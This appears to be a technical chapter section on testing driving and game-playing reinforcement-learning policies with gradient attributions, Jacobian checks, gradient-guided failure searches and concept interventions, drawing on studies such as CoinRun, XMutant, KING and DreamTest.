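Engineers can use attributions to test a policy if they decide beforehand what scores a sound policy should have. For example, the motorway policy should brake harder as closing speed rises, and the vehicle's position within the lane should not affect braking. Engineers can check both on thousands of recorded observations, with a few backward passes per observation, then use the same gradients to choose which situations to run in a simulator.

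### Three tests of the policy Jacobian

| Test | Input | Computation | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and size | Observations with a car ahead | Slope of braking with respect to closing speed | Between 0.1 and 0.6 every time |
| Irrelevance | Observations with the car inside its lane | Slope of braking with respect to lane offset | At most 0.2 in magnitude every time |
| Worst small change | Any observations, a typical error for each sensor and a tolerable change for each action component | Largest singular value of the rescaled Jacobian | At most 1 |

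The numerical limits are invented, but the expected sign follows from holding the car's own speed fixed. If closing speed then rises, the car ahead must be slower, so braking should increase. The lower limit catches a policy that hardly reacts, and the upper limit catches one whose corrections overshoot. The irrelevance test needs a tolerance because trained networks rarely have slopes of exactly zero. It also needs the full gradient, because treating attention as fixed can hide a concept's influence.

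The third test looks for the combination of small sensor errors that disturbs the action most. Let $e_j$ be the typical error of sensor $j$ and $t_i$ the tolerable change in action component $i$. Rescaling the Jacobian removes the units:

$$\tilde J_{ij} = J_{ij}\,\frac{e_j}{t_i}, \qquad \sigma_{\max} = \max_{\lVert z \rVert = 1} \lVert \tilde J z \rVert$$

Here $z$ lists the sensor errors as multiples of their typical size. The largest singular value of $\tilde J$, $\sigma_{\max}$, is the biggest change in the action that a $z$ of length 1 can cause, as long as the slopes stay constant. For a policy with two action components, two backward passes give both rows of $\tilde J$, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the square root of the larger eigenvalue of the two-by-two matrix $\tilde J \tilde J^\top$. The same method works equally well for four inputs or 6,400.

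The following table applies the tests to an invented policy. The typical sensor errors are 0.5 metres per second for own speed, 2 metres for the gap, 1 metre per second for closing speed and 0.1 metres for lane offset. The tolerances are 0.5 metres per second squared for braking and 0.5 degrees for steering.

| Invented data | Following by day | Very short gap | Following at night |
|---|---|---|---|
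| Braking per m/s of own speed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Braking per metre of gap | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Braking per m/s of closing speed | 0.3 | −0.05 | 0.3 |
| Braking per metre of lane offset | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Steering (degrees) per metre of lane offset | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Sign and size | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Irrelevance | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| Largest singular value | 0.80 | 0.80 | **1.09** |

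At the very short gap, the policy brakes slightly less as the closing speed rises. The worst-case test does not catch this because the slope is small. At night, lane offset affects both braking and steering, so a single error in measuring it disturbs both. The worst combination of sensor errors is mainly a lane offset that reads 9 centimetres too high and a closing speed that reads 0.4 metres per second too high. It changes braking by 0.41 metres per second squared and steering by 0.36 degrees. Each change is within its own tolerance, but together they exceed the limit.

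The singular value is a suitable measure only if large errors in several sensors rarely coincide. If every sensor can be off by its typical error at once, the relevant figure for braking is the sum of the absolute values in the rescaled row for braking. At night this sum is 1.5, which corresponds to 0.75 metres per second squared, well above the tolerance.

Adding random noise to the inputs is a poor substitute for this test. For one action component and $n$ rescaled inputs, a random change typically has $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the effect of the worst change of the same length. With 6,400 pixels, the worst change therefore has 80 times the effect of a typical random one. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) also found that random trials miss the largest errors, in simulations of a device that computes with waves. In all 120 models, a search within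 the device's specifications found a larger error than any of 1,000 random trials. The error was typically 1.8 times the worst of 200 random trials, and gradient search found these larger errors fastest. The device is not a policy, but testing it involves the same problem of finding a rare bad direction among many harmless ones.

### Searching for failures

Gradients can also guide a search for situations in which the policy fails:

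1. List realistic edits to recorded observations, such as a gap 5 metres shorter or a pedestrian at the roadside.
2. Multiply each edit by the gradient of the action, and rank the edits by how far they should push the action in a dangerous direction.
3. Run the real policy on the highest-ranked edited observations and keep those where the action changes as predicted.
4. Recreate these situations in a simulator, run the policy in closed loop and count the episodes that end in failure.

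Step 3 removes false leads, such as the pedestrian's slope in the two-hazard policy, which has the wrong sign for a large change. The ranking can also miss harmful edits whose slope is zero, so the candidates should include some chosen at random.

No published method appears to follow all four steps and report its failure counts against random search. The closest is *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025), which uses attributions of the tested network itself. For a driving-assistance system, it represents a road by points along its centre line and computes a heat map of the camera image. It moves points near the strongest areas of the map and drives the new road in a simulator until the car leaves the road. It found up to 27 percent more failures than DeepJanus, an existing tool that changes the points at random, and was up to twice as fast. The gain in failures was larger for handwritten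 digits, reaching 125 percent. One likely reason for the difference is that a road causes a failure through a sequence of images, while each heat map explains only one.

Other methods use the gradient of a separate model that predicts failure. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained a small network on the logs of an agent's training episodes to predict whether the agent would fail from a given starting configuration, such as the positions of parked cars. Their search changes the configuration parameter with the largest gradient in the direction that raises the predicted chance of failure, then runs the agent. The table shows the average number of failures in 100 tests. Where there are two numbers, the first is for random changes and the second for gradient-guided ones.

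| Search | Parking | Walking humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random configurations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hill climbing from random starts | 4 → 6 | 1 → 4 | 3 → 2 |
| Genetic search from random starts | 6 → 8 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 5 |
| Hill climbing from known failures | 5 → 13 | 2 → 3 | 4 → 11 |
| Genetic search from known failures | 11 → 27 | 2 → 4 | 22 → 42 |

The searches as a group clearly beat random testing, but the gradient helped consistently only when the search started from configurations in which the agent had failed during training. In the parking task, replaying those configurations produced 31 failures, more than any search found.

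*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted only novel failures, those whose configurations did not match a failure already in the training log. It replaced the failure predictor with a world model, a network that predicts the episode step by step, including the agent's actions. The table gives the number of novel failures per 50 simulator runs, using an average of ten world models.

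| Search with the world model | Parking | Walking humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of 3,000 random configurations | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Genetic search from known failures | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| Gradient hill climbing from known failures | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |

Purely random testing found fewer than one novel failure in parking and driving, and at most four with the humanoid. A good predictor of failure therefore helps a lot, but following its gradient was the best strategy only for parking. In driving, 33.0 of the 36.8 failures that the genetic search found were exact copies of known ones. Gradient hill climbing took 30 to 40 hours in driving, compared with about half an hour for ranking random configurations, because it often failed to construct a valid road. The counts of novel failures are also inflated, since a tiny change to a known failure counts as new. Xu and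 colleagues address this by also grouping the failures by the agent's behaviour.

If the simulator is differentiable, gradients can be computed through the closed loop. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the steering and acceleration of other cars to make them collide with the tested car. Changing another car's path affects its distance from the tested car directly, and also indirectly because the tested policy reacts to the change. *KING* computes gradients only through the direct effect, although the policy still reacts in every simulation. Its success rate at causing collisions was 20 percent higher than that of search without gradients. Including the gradient through the policy gave worse results for the same computing budget, because each step took longer. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that this gradient becomes more important as policies get harder to defeat.

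*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) differentiates through the policy, the simulator and the image renderer. A search for the single worst case tends to return one failure repeatedly, so the method samples many failures, favouring situations that are both likely and harmful, and uses them to repair the policy. The gradient version needed up to half as many iterations as comparable methods without gradients. Because it uses the gradient of the cost of a whole episode, it accounts for how actions affect later observations, which an attribution of a single action does not.

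### Finding and removing what an agent detects in CoinRun

In a 2020 study of the video game CoinRun, researchers used attribution to develop a testable claim about a network from one of its failures. The player runs through a randomly generated level, avoids enemies and buzzsaws, and earns a reward only for reaching the coin at the end. The researchers trained a convolutional network without memory for about 2 billion steps. From a single 64-by-64 image, it outputs probabilities for nine actions and a *value*, roughly the chance of completing the level.

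The researchers applied integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, to the activations of the third of the network's five convolutional layers instead of the pixels. The scores measure contributions to the network's value estimate, and the same calculation works for an action's output. To make thousands of scores readable, the researchers grouped channels that tended to receive attribution together into a few directions. They named each direction after the image patches that activated it most, such as "coin", "buzzsaw" or "enemy moving left". An interface showed which objects raised or lowered the value estimate in each frame.

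The agent failed fewer than 1 percent of levels, and the researchers could usually explain the failures they examined. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory of it, jumped too far to the right. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform it was about to land on moved out of view. Unlucky random draws of actions often contributed to the failures.

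The researchers also looked for moments when events turned out much better or worse than the value implied, and found that the network had misidentified two objects. It mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, which raised the value from 95 to 98 percent for one step. It also mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw, which lowered the value from 94 to 85 percent. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. An incorrect value attribution can therefore reveal a perception error before it causes harm.

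To test the names, the researchers edited the network. If $v$ is the direction for buzzsaws, multiplying the activations by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes everything along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. They built this matrix into the weights of the next layer, then ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
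|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits caused the expected failures and few others, which is strong evidence that the directions matter for avoiding the objects they are named after. The rise in collisions with enemies moving right is easily explained, since enemies can turn around. But the buzzsaw edit increased failures only about 39 percent as much as making buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must also detect buzzsaws in other ways. If a test found no remaining attribution along the "buzzsaw" direction, it would be wrong to conclude that the edited agent was completely blind to buzzsaws.

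The study also shows why a wrong sign needs investigation before it counts as a fault. Some buzzsaws had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution next to it. The researchers' best guess was that the attribution was split among correlated features. For example, if coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a level, a network could add 1 percent to the value for each, or add 3 percent for the coin and subtract 1 percent for the wall. The totals are the same when both appear but differ when a wall appears without a coin, so that is the situation to test.

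Attributions were also easier to read when training was more varied. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed 99 percent of unseen levels, while those trained on only 100 completed about 63 percent and had far fewer features that made sense to the researchers. The researchers rated the features subjectively and called the link between variety and readability highly unproven. If the link holds, attribution will be least helpful for policies with little variety in their training, which most need testing because they fail more often in new situations.

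### Confirming an attribution by changing a concept

When the concept is a separate number in the network, changing it directly is simpler than editing weights. Pravetz did this in *Prism* (2026) with agents that play Go on a seven-by-seven board. He sorted each agent's internal activations into 64 clusters and trained a new policy that receives only the number of the current cluster. He calls each cluster a concept. In 500 positions, he replaced the concept with each of five others, and the chosen move changed in 69.4 percent of the 2,500 trials. In the median position, four of the five replacements changed the move.

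This result confirms that the concepts control the moves, which the design already ensured because the policy has no other information about the position. The figure mainly measures how often two concepts lead to different moves. The clusters also aren't labeled with human concepts, so the test cannot show that the policy responds to a threat or a weak group of stones.

In a second, more informative test, Pravetz let the agent play normally except when a chosen concept was active, when he replaced its moves with random legal ones. The most common concept was active in 33.0 percent of positions, but disrupting it lowered the win rate only from 100 to 90.6 percent. Disrupting another, active in 15.4 percent of positions, lowered it to 51.8 percent. A concept's frequency is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The win rates warrant some caution, because another of his agents won 98 percent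 of its games with a policy that always received the same concept, which suggests that the opponent was easy to exploit.

The same method failed on Breakout, where the original agent scored 15.1 points per life and the version restricted to concepts scored 0.3, the same as random play. The right move depends on the ball's speed and direction, which the clusters do not capture. Before testing a policy by changing its concepts, one should check that the concepts contain enough information for it to work.

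In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) used concepts with human names, such as the position of a key or whether a door is open. When they corrupted the concept predictions in four games, for instance by changing each discrete concept at random with 20 percent probability, reward fell sharply. They then restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with those that helped most individually, and reward rose as they corrected more. In two examples from a game where the agent must unlock a door, correcting only the "door open" concept was enough to correct the action.

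These interventions show that the policy uses the named values, although leakage can still make a concept carry more information than its name describes. Ye and colleagues also ranked concepts by how much correcting each one improved reward, and one could check gradients directly by comparing this ranking with a ranking by attribution. A large difference would show that the gradient is a poor guide to which concepts matter over a whole game.

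Some concepts matter only in certain states, so the choice of test cases matters. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) defines a concept as decision-relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that need different actions. For instance, a door's location is useful only if the agent can first get the key. A good test of such a concept uses pairs of states that match in every other concept but have different best actions. If the policy acts the same in both states of a pair, it is not using the concept when it should.

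### What a passed test can miss

**Saturation.** If a policy is already braking at full force, all its slopes are near zero, so it passes the irrelevance test even for concepts it depends on. Attributing the raw output instead fixes this only if the output layer is what saturates. Otherwise, the solution is to make large changes to the concept and rerun the policy.

Suppose a policy brakes only when its "pedestrian" score exceeds 0.5. The gradient with respect to that score is zero at both 0.2 and 0.8, even though raising the score from 0.2 to 0.8 makes the policy brake. Sweeping the score through its whole range reveals the jump. Some concepts matter only in combination, as the pedestrian did once the car ahead had gone, so it is worth sweeping pairs too. With ten concepts and five values for each, testing all pairs takes 1,125 runs per observation, which is practical for a small network.

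**Unvisited states.** If 1,000 independent observations all pass, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of similar observations would fail. For a policy that acts ten times a second, that could still mean a failure every 33 seconds. Consecutive frames are also far from independent, so an hour of driving provides much less evidence than 36,000 independent observations would. The calculation does not apply to situations missing from the recording. Failure searches and constructed scenarios can cover some of these. Once the policy is in use, a monitor can warn when an observation falls outside the tested range.

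**Growth over an episode.** A small change in one action alters the next observation, which alters the next action. If $\delta_t$ is a small deviation in the state at step $t$, then

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (A + BJ)\,\delta_t$$

where $A$ describes how the state would evolve with the action fixed, $B$ describes how the action affects the next state, and $J$ is the policy Jacobian. If every step enlarges the deviation by 5 percent, 1 centimetre becomes 1.3 metres after 100 steps. Making $J$ small does not prevent this. A policy that ignores its sensors has a Jacobian of zero and passes the worst-case test perfectly, but a walking robot with such a policy would soon fall over. The remedy is to multiply the matrices $A + BJ$ over many steps and find the largest singular value of the product, or to run whole episodes with and without the initial change.

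Closed-loop results can be unreliable. When Xu and colleagues reran 5,162 driving configurations from the training log with the final agent, 10 percent had a different outcome. Of these, 227 changed from failure to success and 291 from success to failure. Further training and randomness in the simulator can cause such changes, so engineers should repeat the tests for every new version of a policy and run each configuration several times. Biagiola and Tonella ran each humanoid and driving configuration ten times and counted a configuration as a failure if the agent failed more than half of the runs. This criterion is too lenient for a safety test, because a road on which the car crashes in four of ten runs would pass.
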